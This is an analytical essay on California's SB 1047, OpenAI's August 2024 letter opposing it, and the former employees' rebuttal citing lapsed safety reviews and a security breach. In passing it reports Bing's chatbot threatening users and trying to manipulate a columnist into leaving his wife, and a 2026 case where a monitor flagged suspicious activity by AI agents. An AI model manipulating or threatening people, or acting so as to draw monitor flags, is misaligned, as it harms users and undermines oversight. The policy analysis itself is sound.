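Kokotajlo would have had another problem because he no longer worked at OpenAI. The bill took its basic definition of an employee from *Section 1132.4* of the California Labor Code (2023), a 1976 provision in a chapter on professional strikebreakers. That definition covers a person who "performs services for wages or salary", in the present tense, and does not mention former staff. Section 1102.5 mentions former employment only to stop a new employer from punishing someone for whistleblowing in an earlier job.

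A judge might still have read the definition to include former employees, because California courts interpret the Labor Code generously in favour of workers. But SB 1047's whistleblower section would have been in the Business and Professions Code. Its drafters also added officers, contractors and unpaid advisers to the definition but not former employees, which suggests they did not mean to include them.

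The bill would have been more useful to Kokotajlo before he resigned. While still employed, he could have given the attorney general confidential information about a serious danger, and OpenAI could not have used his employment contract to stop him. If the company had later taken his equity because of this, he would have had a good argument that it was unlawful retaliation, since he was an employee when he made the report, though the bill's text does not settle the question.

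Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval, in breach of OpenAI's internal safety rules. He told CalMatters that SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

That is doubtful under the final text. Even the most advanced models of mid-2024 were well below the bill's size threshold, so a model from 2022 almost certainly would not have been a covered model. Without a covered model, OpenAI would not have needed a safety and security protocol, and Section 22607 would not have applied to it.

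Kokotajlo's claim is more convincing when applied to a similar incident involving a later model covered by the bill. OpenAI would have had a legal duty to follow its protocol. If that protocol required approval before a partner could release the model, an employee who saw the release go ahead without approval could have reported a breach. Kokotajlo thought such a duty was necessary because he did not trust the company to follow its own procedures when money and reputation were at stake. Even so, he did not think the bill was enough to prevent the potential harms of AI.

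## OpenAI's letter against the bill, 21 August 2024

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon sent copies to Newsom and the members of the Assembly a week before the Assembly's final vote. Wiener had just made his August amendments, and Kwon asked for no further changes. He objected that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.

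He thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions and wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, especially its focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely. He also accepted that states had a role in AI policy, such as passing laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and helping to build data centres and power plants.

Kwon's letter did not mention the bill's whistleblower section, although he had written to five senators about OpenAI's exit agreements three weeks earlier. Readers could not tell whether the company would have accepted a law protecting staff who told the state about dangers.

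### National security and scarce experts

Kwon mainly argued that the bill dealt with matters of national security, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He thought the federal government was best placed to manage these risks, through bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department. SB 1047 would instead have relied on California's attorney general and a state Board of Frontier Models.

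SB 1047 would have required companies to test their models, write a safety plan and take reasonable care. Kwon did not explain how this would interfere with federal work. Federal agencies have information that California lacks, including classified information about weapons, but the bill did not make the state responsible for tracking terrorists or responding to a biological attack. The AI Safety Institute could not have imposed the same requirements in August 2024. It wrote guidance and tested models with companies' cooperation, but it had no power to compel them.

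Wiener answered the same day in a statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He argued that testing models for catastrophic abilities could only strengthen national security. He cited the support of John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Their support counts against the idea that the bill would have harmed the country's defences, though it does not prove that a state should do this work.

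Kwon also warned that states would compete with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks. The worry was reasonable because California would have needed staff who could tell a good safety protocol from a bad one. But he did not estimate how many people the state would hire, and Wiener had just removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, which would have needed many such experts. Private auditors would have needed similar experts, but the companies would have paid for them.

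### A patchwork of state laws

Kwon preferred a single federal policy to a patchwork of state laws, which he thought would hold back innovation and weaken the country's position against China. The concern makes sense for frontier models, because a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If New York and California demanded different tests, the developer would have to run both, and the strictest state could in practice set the rules for the whole country. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) raised a similar concern with Newsom on 22 August, fearing that a patchwork would discourage small businesses from using open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

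In 2024 this was a prediction, because no other state had passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Companies would have had only California's law to follow, although other states might later have written their own.

Kwon was willing to work with states on laws about hiring software, even though fifty different ones would burden a company with customers across the country. He treated frontier models differently because of national security and international competition. His argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore also much weaker for anyone who doubts that those concerns rule out a state law.

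He ended by comparing AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said were regulated mainly by the federal government. The internet only partly fits that description. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that California had passed its own laws on data privacy, social media and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally) because Congress had not acted. Wiener had sent that letter on 11 August to Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee and one of the bill's main critics in Congress.

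### Would companies leave California?

According to Kwon, the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He quoted a letter that Lofgren had sent Wiener on 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. In it she warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California".

Wiener replied that leaving California would not exempt companies from the bill, which applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. He added that the exodus the technology industry had predicted over the state's data privacy law never happened.

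Lofgren had a precedent for companies withholding models. Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because of the rules there. On Wiener's reading of SB 1047, though, withholding one model would not have freed a company from the bill's safety tests, which OpenAI had already promised to carry out. The company would have had to stop doing any business in California, which he called the fifth-largest economy in the world. Kwon gave no estimate of what compliance would cost and no evidence that engineers would leave.

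### What the federal government was doing

Kwon also argued that federal efforts were already under way. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, several international declarations and three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed.

He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he said included voluntary commitments. But the companies' voluntary commitments were separate from the order and predated it. The order, issued in October 2023, mainly instructed federal agencies. It also required developers to tell the government about their safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. However, it gave no agency the power to stop a dangerous release, and a new president could revoke it. The Republican Party had promised to do so in its July 2024 platform.

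Kwon presented the three bills as examples of efforts in Congress to regulate frontier models, but they would have regulated very little:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would have formally established the AI Safety Institute and had it set standards and guidelines, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Maginative's *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills* adds that it would have created public datasets for training AI and told agencies to look for regulations that hold back innovation.
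- The CREATE AI Act would have given a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme run by the National Science Foundation, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains.
- The NSF AI Education Act would have supported education and professional training in AI.

None of these bills would have required a company to test a model, publish a safety plan or protect a whistleblower. A Senate committee had advanced them that summer, as Heilweil reported for FedScoop, but neither chamber had passed any of them.

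Wiener agreed with Kwon that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but he did not expect it to. He had told Lofgren that, apart from the law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". That is an exaggeration, because in 2022 Congress approved large subsidies for making computer chips. He was closer to the truth about the regulation of technology companies, as Congress had debated data privacy for years without passing a general law.

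Even if SB 1047 had become law, Congress could have replaced it with a national standard at any time, because federal law can override state law (preemption). If California had waited and Congress had done nothing, the public would have had to keep relying on the companies' promises.

### The stronger case from Lofgren and Eshoo

Wiener's most quoted reply to OpenAI, that its letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", is nearly right. Kwon did name the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state being in charge of them and did not discuss what the protocols should contain. He could have sent much the same letter about almost any state law on frontier safety. But Wiener went too far when he concluded that OpenAI appeared to accept the core provisions as reasonable and workable, because Kwon had not said that.

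Other opponents did criticise the bill's contents. In her letter of 7 August, Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support it. She said researchers had no standard tests that could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, yet the bill tied developers' liability to guidance that nobody had written. She thought the bill neglected harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and expected developers to stop releasing open-source models if they could be liable for what others did with them.

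Lofgren made one clear mistake when she wrote that developers would have to be able to switch off their models at any time, and that this would scare away anyone who wanted to build a product on an open model. As Wiener pointed out, the shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made a better case on 19 August in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly. (Anna Eshoo was a Democratic representative from Palo Alto.) They welcomed some of the amendments, including the new requirements for public reporting. They had defended California's privacy laws and clean-air rules against preemption, so they did not object to state regulation in general. But they believed AI safety was different because the federal interest was so large and only the federal government could negotiate international rules.

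They also doubted that the bill would keep anyone from building a weapon. If California restricted the release of a dangerous modified model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could still download it. They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

Physical controls work whichever AI model an attacker uses, but they would do little about cyberattacks, which the bill also covered and which need no special materials. The argument about immature science is strongest against detailed technical rules, and SB 1047 mostly left companies to write their own protocols. Wiener noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published draft guidance in July, and he argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never act. A federal regulator would also have lacked reliable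 tests, so the immature science is not a reason to prefer Congress to California.

Lofgren supported the whistleblower section in both letters. In the second, she and Eshoo pointed to "recent reporting" to justify it and cited the Washington Post's article on the SEC complaint against OpenAI. Kwon quoted Lofgren's first letter but left out her support for that section. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members of Congress who had urged the veto to pass the parts they had said they liked. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* lists whistleblower protections among the group's requests.

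### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic would have had the same duties as OpenAI, but it negotiated over the text. In its July letter to Wicks, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill if it abolished the Frontier Model Division, dropped the rules for computing clusters and gave companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents. It also wanted whistleblower protection limited to direct employees who reported false statements about a safety protocol or failures to follow it, because it feared that broader protection would lead to spurious reports and leaks of intellectual property. Wiener accepted some of these changes but kept the broad whistleblower protections, the 72-hour deadline and the cluster rules. On 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs (Anthropic,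 2024). He still objected to the whistleblower section and to the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, but he considered compliance feasible. Anthropic was also based in San Francisco and employed hundreds of people in California, so his view counts against Kwon's prediction of an exodus. Amodei agreed that in theory the federal government might handle national security risks best, but he worried that Congress would not act in time, because he thought serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years.

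### Altman's testimony in 2023

Fifteen months before Kwon's letter, Sam Altman had asked Congress for rules that were in some ways stricter than SB 1047. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that government regulation would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would introduce if it were up to them, Altman said he wanted a new agency that would license the development of the most capable models and could take a licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results.

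The following month, Altman (2023) repeated his support for licensing in written answers, *Questions for the Record*, saying that OpenAI supported registration, disclosure and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. He said it was still unclear how a law should define these models and avoid burdening smaller firms. He also thought liability rules should take into account whether a developer had built reasonable safeguards, and warned that companies could benefit at society's expense if the rules were too lax.

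SB 1047 had much in common with these proposals, including safety assessments before release, yearly audits, the reasonable-care standard and a cost threshold that exempted smaller firms. The largest difference was that the bill required no licence, so a company would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model. Wiener had pointed this out to Lofgren, calling Altman's approach more invasive than his own.

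OpenAI could consistently support federal rules and oppose a state bill. Altman was speaking to Congress about a national agency, and he could sincerely have believed that no state should do that agency's job. But if OpenAI still held the view he expressed in 2023, Kwon's letter was an obvious place to call for a federal licensing agency, mandatory tests or independent audits. Kwon mentioned none of these, and the federal measures he praised were mostly voluntary commitments and bills about standards, research and education. A preference for federal regulation can explain why OpenAI opposed a California law, but not why Kwon did not ask for the strict federal rules that Altman had proposed. Saunders and Kokotajlo criticised Altman over this change the next day.

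Altman moved further from his earlier position when he testified in the Senate again in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he called for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Tech Policy Press noted that he repeatedly rejected specific proposals. By then President Trump had taken office and prioritized removing what he saw as barriers to AI innovation. Altman's testimony therefore cannot show whether OpenAI sincerely wanted binding federal rules in August 2024.

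## The reply from William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, 22 August 2024

Saunders and Kokotajlo answered Kwon the next day in a letter to Newsom, state Senate leader Mike McGuire, and Assembly speaker Robert Rivas. The Assembly's final vote on the bill was six days away. Politico saw the letter first, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024).

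Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop them safely, honestly and responsibly. OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047 disappointed but did not surprise them.

### The argument

The letter moves back and forth between charges against OpenAI, praise for the bill and replies to Kwon. Put in order, its argument has five steps:

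1. AI companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence. On the way they may create systems that could help someone launch an unprecedented cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
2. If a company does something seriously unsafe, its employees will be the first to know.
3. OpenAI pressed departing employees to give up their right to criticise it, and it did not keep to its own safety procedures.
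4. The public therefore cannot rely on what AI companies choose to promise and disclose.
5. SB 1047 would make companies publish their safety plans, protect employees who warn the attorney general, and allow penalties if a company misled the public and this led to harm or an imminent threat.

For the first step, Saunders and Kokotajlo cited an article by 25 scientists in *Science* and a remark by Altman that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". As former employees, they were best placed to support the third step, for which they made five accusations against the company.

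Two of these claims need little checking. OpenAI's own documents show that it threatened to take away vested equity from people who would not sign its exit agreement. Prominent safety researchers, including co-founders, had also left, and Leike had publicly criticised the company's safety culture. But people leave for different reasons. Kokotajlo could not speak to the reasons behind all the resignations when Goldman (2024) interviewed him for *Exodus at OpenAI*. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that August, wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving.

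The other three charges concerned GPT-4 in India, Bing's chatbot and OpenAI's security, including the dismissal of a colleague.

### GPT-4 in India

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that an early deployment of GPT-4 in India had directly violated OpenAI's safety procedures, citing a New York Times article by Roose (2024). Kokotajlo was Roose's source for the story, so the citation added no independent evidence, though Microsoft later provided some.

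OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the tests. He said the board learned of them through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

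Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald's copy of the article still carries this denial. After publication, Shaw reversed himself and said that Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

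Microsoft admitted the main fact against its own interest, so it is well documented. The letter leaves out that Microsoft ran the trial, that it was small, and that the model was an early version. OpenAI's share of the blame is less clear. It failed to enforce a procedure if Microsoft went around the joint board without telling it, but its managers may have known and let it happen, which would mean they ignored the procedure. OpenAI's statement to Roose was about its general record and did not address the episode.

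Microsoft has said that the two companies set up the board in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and used it for GPT-4. That is consistent with Shaw's second statement only if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian trial had started. A company could truthfully report that it had reviewed a model without revealing that some of the public had used it before the review.

Later evidence has mostly strengthened the charge. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors about the trial. One independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Journal's Keach Hagey, describes a related incident from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the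 directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

More came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model had posed a huge risk. She worried about the precedent because she thought the company needed processes that people reliably followed before its technology became more powerful.

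The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had argued that OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what happened with the safety reviews.

### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing in February 2023, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released under that name. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that the chatbot had threatened users and tried to manipulate them, and they linked to articles in Time and the New York Times. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Time reported that it had threatened several people, including a student who had published its confidential instructions. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, saying that very long ones could confuse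 the model.

Nobody disputes that these conversations took place. But the chatbot could not carry out its threats, and nothing it did came close to meeting SB 1047's definition of critical harm.

OpenAI's responsibility is harder to judge. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot based on the unreleased model. This counts in OpenAI's favour, as its staff apparently anticipated the problem. But Shaw told Roose that a predecessor of the joint safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. If both accounts are right, the companies' review process approved the product despite the warning. Shaw's claim deserves some caution because he made it in the same statement as the denial about India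 that he later withdrew.

The letter says only that OpenAI "provided technology" to the chatbot, which is accurate. The episode is evidence that a safety review can take place and still fail, but unlike the Indian trial, it does not show that OpenAI broke a promise.

### The security breach

Saunders and Kokotajlo also contrasted OpenAI's claim to have "strict internal security controls", a phrase they took from Altman's written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, with a major breach at the company. The breach happened in early 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

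A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They chose not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

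Two people gave The Times this account anonymously. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that the company had begun investing in security years before it released ChatGPT.

The charge is stronger than the letter makes it, because Altman assured the Senate about security roughly a month after OpenAI's executives had told their own staff about the breach. His statement could still have been true, since a company can guard its models well even if its discussion forum is poorly protected. But the senators could not judge this for themselves, because they did not know about the breach.

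SB 1047 probably would not have revealed the hack. The bill required companies to report the theft of a covered model's weights, but the hacker took descriptions of the technology. OpenAI also had no covered model at the time. Even at a company that had one, a similar theft might have stayed secret unless it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

The letter also mentions "a series of other internal security concerns" without citing a source. Fortune (2024) had reported in July that OpenAI had fixed a ChatGPT app by encrypting users' conversations, but that flaw was in a product and is little evidence of how the company protected its research.

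### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Saunders and Kokotajlo's last accusation about security was that OpenAI had fired a colleague "in part for raising concerns about security practices". The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, whom OpenAI dismissed in spring 2024.

Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and technical secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He also says that when OpenAI later fired him, someone told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

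OpenAI's main stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked information. Some months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He said that he had removed the confidential parts first, and that OpenAI could object only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which was already part of his team's public mission. The company also complained that he had not been forthcoming during its investigation and had discussed policy with outsiders in ways it did not like. He was close to receiving equity worth nearly a million dollars, which OpenAI offered him if he signed the exit documents, but he refused.

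Mowshowitz noted in June that he had seen no denial from OpenAI. In July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation". Saunders and Kokotajlo cited the article containing her denial as their source for the breach, but did not mention the denial.

Everyone agrees that Aschenbrenner warned the board and that OpenAI later fired him, but not that the warning contributed to his dismissal. No public document shows whether it did. Saunders and Kokotajlo may have known more from their time at the company, but this is the least well supported of their charges because they offered only his account and presented it as fact.

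Aschenbrenner's case is also awkward for SB 1047. He raised his concerns in a memo to the company's own board, and the bill gave weaker protection to employees who reported internally. To be sure of protection, someone in his position would have had to send the memo to the state as well.

### Had OpenAI already agreed to the bill's requirements?

Saunders and Kokotajlo used these incidents to argue that promises were not enough. They also argued that SB 1047 would add little to OpenAI's obligations, because the company had "already largely agreed to" its requirements in the voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. In their view, the main difference was that the bill would force companies to show they were keeping these promises and hold them accountable if they were not. Wiener had made much the same claim in May.

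The texts of the two sets of commitments support this only in part:

| Duty under SB 1047 | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for severe risks before release | Yes, with internal and external testing | Yes |
| Protect model weights from theft | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety plan | No, but report each model's capabilities and limits | Yes |
| Withhold a model if the risk is too high | No | Yes, by limits the company sets |
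| Be able to shut a model down | No | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No, but explain any role for outsiders |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No, but share information about risks | No, but share information with governments |
| Protect employees who report dangers | No | No |

The match is close for the first four duties, the core of the bill. OpenAI had already gone beyond its Seoul promise in its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, which ruled out releasing a model if the risk remained high after safeguards. Altman had also told senators it was "vital" that companies meet safety requirements, including internal and external tests before release and the publication of results. Warren and Trahan quoted that testimony back to him two weeks before the letter.

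The other four duties were mostly new. Saunders and Kokotajlo were right that companies had agreed to much of the bill, but wrong to suggest that enforcement was the main thing it added. Neither set of commitments had anything like the bill's whistleblower protections, which the two men cared about a great deal.

The Seoul commitments also let OpenAI decide for itself how much risk was too much and whether it had kept its word, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have decided whether the company had taken reasonable care, partly by looking at what its competitors did. A company could intend to keep a promise and still worry that an attorney general would interpret the promise differently and sue.

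This weakens the letter's claim that OpenAI's opposition raised questions about the strength of its commitments. The company's handling of earlier promises, such as the computing power it had pledged to the Superalignment team, gave better grounds for doubt.

Kokotajlo saw OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 as "in some sense" a betrayal of its earlier strategy. He told Goldman that in 2022 the plan had been to study the long-term risks, get companies to commit voluntarily to what they would do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then use the results as "a template for legislation and regulation".

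### Congress, companies leaving and the European Union

The letter's best rebuttal was on federal action. Saunders and Kokotajlo correctly wrote that the federal measures Kwon praised did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed a better one, so the state had little reason to wait.

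Saunders and Kokotajlo overstated their case when they wrote that Congress had "explicitly said" it was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. Their source was a Punchbowl News article about Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader. Scalise did not speak for Congress, although a majority leader largely controls which bills the House votes on. Their prediction held at least until 2025, when City AM published *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* and the United States still had no binding federal rules of this kind.

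Saunders and Kokotajlo called the fear of a "mass exodus" of AI developers from California "contrived". Kwon had not used that phrase, though he had predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. Neither side offered any figures. Like Wiener, Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. This is a good answer to the idea that an existing company would move to escape the law. It is less convincing about founders who have not yet chosen where to live, since they might prefer a state whose politicians seemed friendlier.

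Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that OpenAI had "said the same thing" about the European Union's AI Act and had not left. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law. European politicians objected, and within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

The precedent shows that Altman had exaggerated the threat of a regulation before. In August 2024, though, it was not yet evidence of how OpenAI would behave under the AI Act, which had entered into force only three weeks earlier. The act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. OpenAI stayed in the EU after they took effect, so the example is stronger now than when Saunders and Kokotajlo used it. The act's strictest rules for such models start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

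The comparison has limits. Altman had talked about OpenAI withdrawing a service from Europe, while Kwon was talking about where people would choose to work. A company can also stay in a market but withhold some products, as Meta did in the EU.

### OpenAI's response

An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. In the statement, OpenAI did not identify which part of the former employees' letter it considered wrong.

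OpenAI had some grounds to complain about the reply. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Altman opposed regulation now that it was "on the table", without mentioning that Kwon had said he favoured federal regulation and supported the intent behind parts of the bill. They disputed that federal measures were adequate, but did not answer Kwon's main argument, that the federal government was better placed to deal with national security threats. They also did not discuss his concern about different rules in different states.

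Saunders and Kokotajlo also cited Altman's statement that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation" as if it were a public promise, but it came from an email he sent to Musk in 2015, before the company existed. Musk later used the email in a lawsuit. Altman's 2023 Senate testimony was much better evidence that he had changed his position.

The letter's strongest accusation was that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith". Kwon proposed no binding federal rules, which is a reason to doubt how much OpenAI wanted them, but it does not show what he or Altman believed about state laws.

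When Goldman asked about Kokotajlo's criticisms a few days later, OpenAI first gave no comment, then sent a statement saying it was proud of its safety record. The statement was almost word for word the one it had given Roose in June. OpenAI did not dispute the account of the Indian trial or the breach on either occasion.

### Objections to arguing from OpenAI's conduct

Even if every charge were true, that alone would not mean California should pass SB 1047. One reason for caution is that Saunders and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because they were unhappy, while most of their colleagues had not. In November 2023 about 95 percent of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter calling for the resignation of the board that had just fired Altman. Mowshowitz doubts that the figure reflects real support for Altman, because Aschenbrenner described pressure to sign, but it is hard to believe that most employees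 shared the two men's distrust.

Kokotajlo was also unusually pessimistic. He told Roose that there was a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. According to Goldman, prominent researchers including Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then chief scientist of AI at Meta, considered such fears overhyped and thought that artificial general intelligence was still decades away. They expected the focus on extreme risks to produce laws that stifled innovation and punished developers, and thought lawmakers should look at how people used AI instead.

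Their disagreement matters for the first step of the argument, which is a forecast, but much less for the charges about what OpenAI had done. Except for the charge about Aschenbrenner's dismissal, these rest on company documents, Microsoft's admission and newspaper reports, so a reader can accept them without sharing Kokotajlo's forecasts or trusting his judgement.

Another complaint was that the whistleblowers had revealed very little. In June, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in Roose's article was about the Indian trial, which Microsoft denied. Microsoft has since withdrawn the denial, but every incident in the August letter had already been in the news. Platformer suggested as one explanation that employees' agreements with the company stopped them from saying more. OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism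 by August, but former employees still had to keep its internal information confidential. Nobody outside the company could tell whether Saunders and Kokotajlo knew of anything worse.

#### No catastrophe had happened

None of the incidents caused serious harm. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* observed that OpenAI's models had not produced any of the doomsday scenarios people feared. Saunders and Kokotajlo had anticipated this point, writing that the lack of serious harm was "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built", and not because companies had safety processes that could handle such systems.

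Many people in the industry would have accepted the first half of that answer in 2024. The New York Times reported in its article on the breach that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful.

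The second half is harder to establish. OpenAI's procedures had failed when little was at stake, and its managers might have been more careful with a model they thought could kill people. The Decoder, a technology news site, made a similar point after OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o, writing that the company might have been reckless or that its managers might have thought the risks of current AI were exaggerated. The site noted that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, and that two students had matched its performance within months.

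Campbell's testimony is the best reply to this. A company finds out whether its staff follow a safety procedure by using it on models that are probably harmless. If managers skip the review whenever they expect a model to pass, it cannot catch a model they have wrongly assumed to be safe. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, took a similar view at the trial. He said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra notes that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and that he was assuming their version of events.

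The incidents therefore gave lawmakers a reason to doubt OpenAI's procedures, but they could not show how the company would handle a dangerous model, which remained unknown until its systems became more capable. In 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by AI agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

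#### One company's faults, a law for all

SB 1047 would have applied to every developer of a covered model, but nearly all the evidence in the letter was about OpenAI. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic for engaging with the bill, although they disagreed with some of the changes it requested. A careful company could reasonably ask why it should pay for audits because a competitor had let a partner skip a safety review.

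The letter does not answer this directly, but its argument holds even if some companies are trustworthy. If one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, voluntary promises protect the public only when every company able to build such a model keeps them. OpenAI's record showed that a leading company could break its own rules without penalty. There is also little reason to think OpenAI was the worst. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell in 2026, she agreed that the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, though she called this a speculative opinion.

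After the Right to Warn letter, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also called for regulation, urging readers of *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* to press Congress to regulate more systematically.

The reply is weaker on the burden of compliance. A law that binds careful companies along with careless ones is easy to defend if it only requires what the careful ones already do. That was true of SB 1047's rules on testing and safety plans, but not of its yearly audits or its deadline for reporting incidents. Those needed a separate justification, and OpenAI's misconduct could provide only part of it.

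#### Would a whistleblower law have been enough?

Someone could accept all the charges and still want a much smaller law. Representative Lofgren took roughly this position, supporting the bill's whistleblower section and opposing the rest. The exit agreements and Aschenbrenner's dismissal fit her view well, because they are evidence that employees needed protection but have no bearing on whether a state should regulate how companies test their models.

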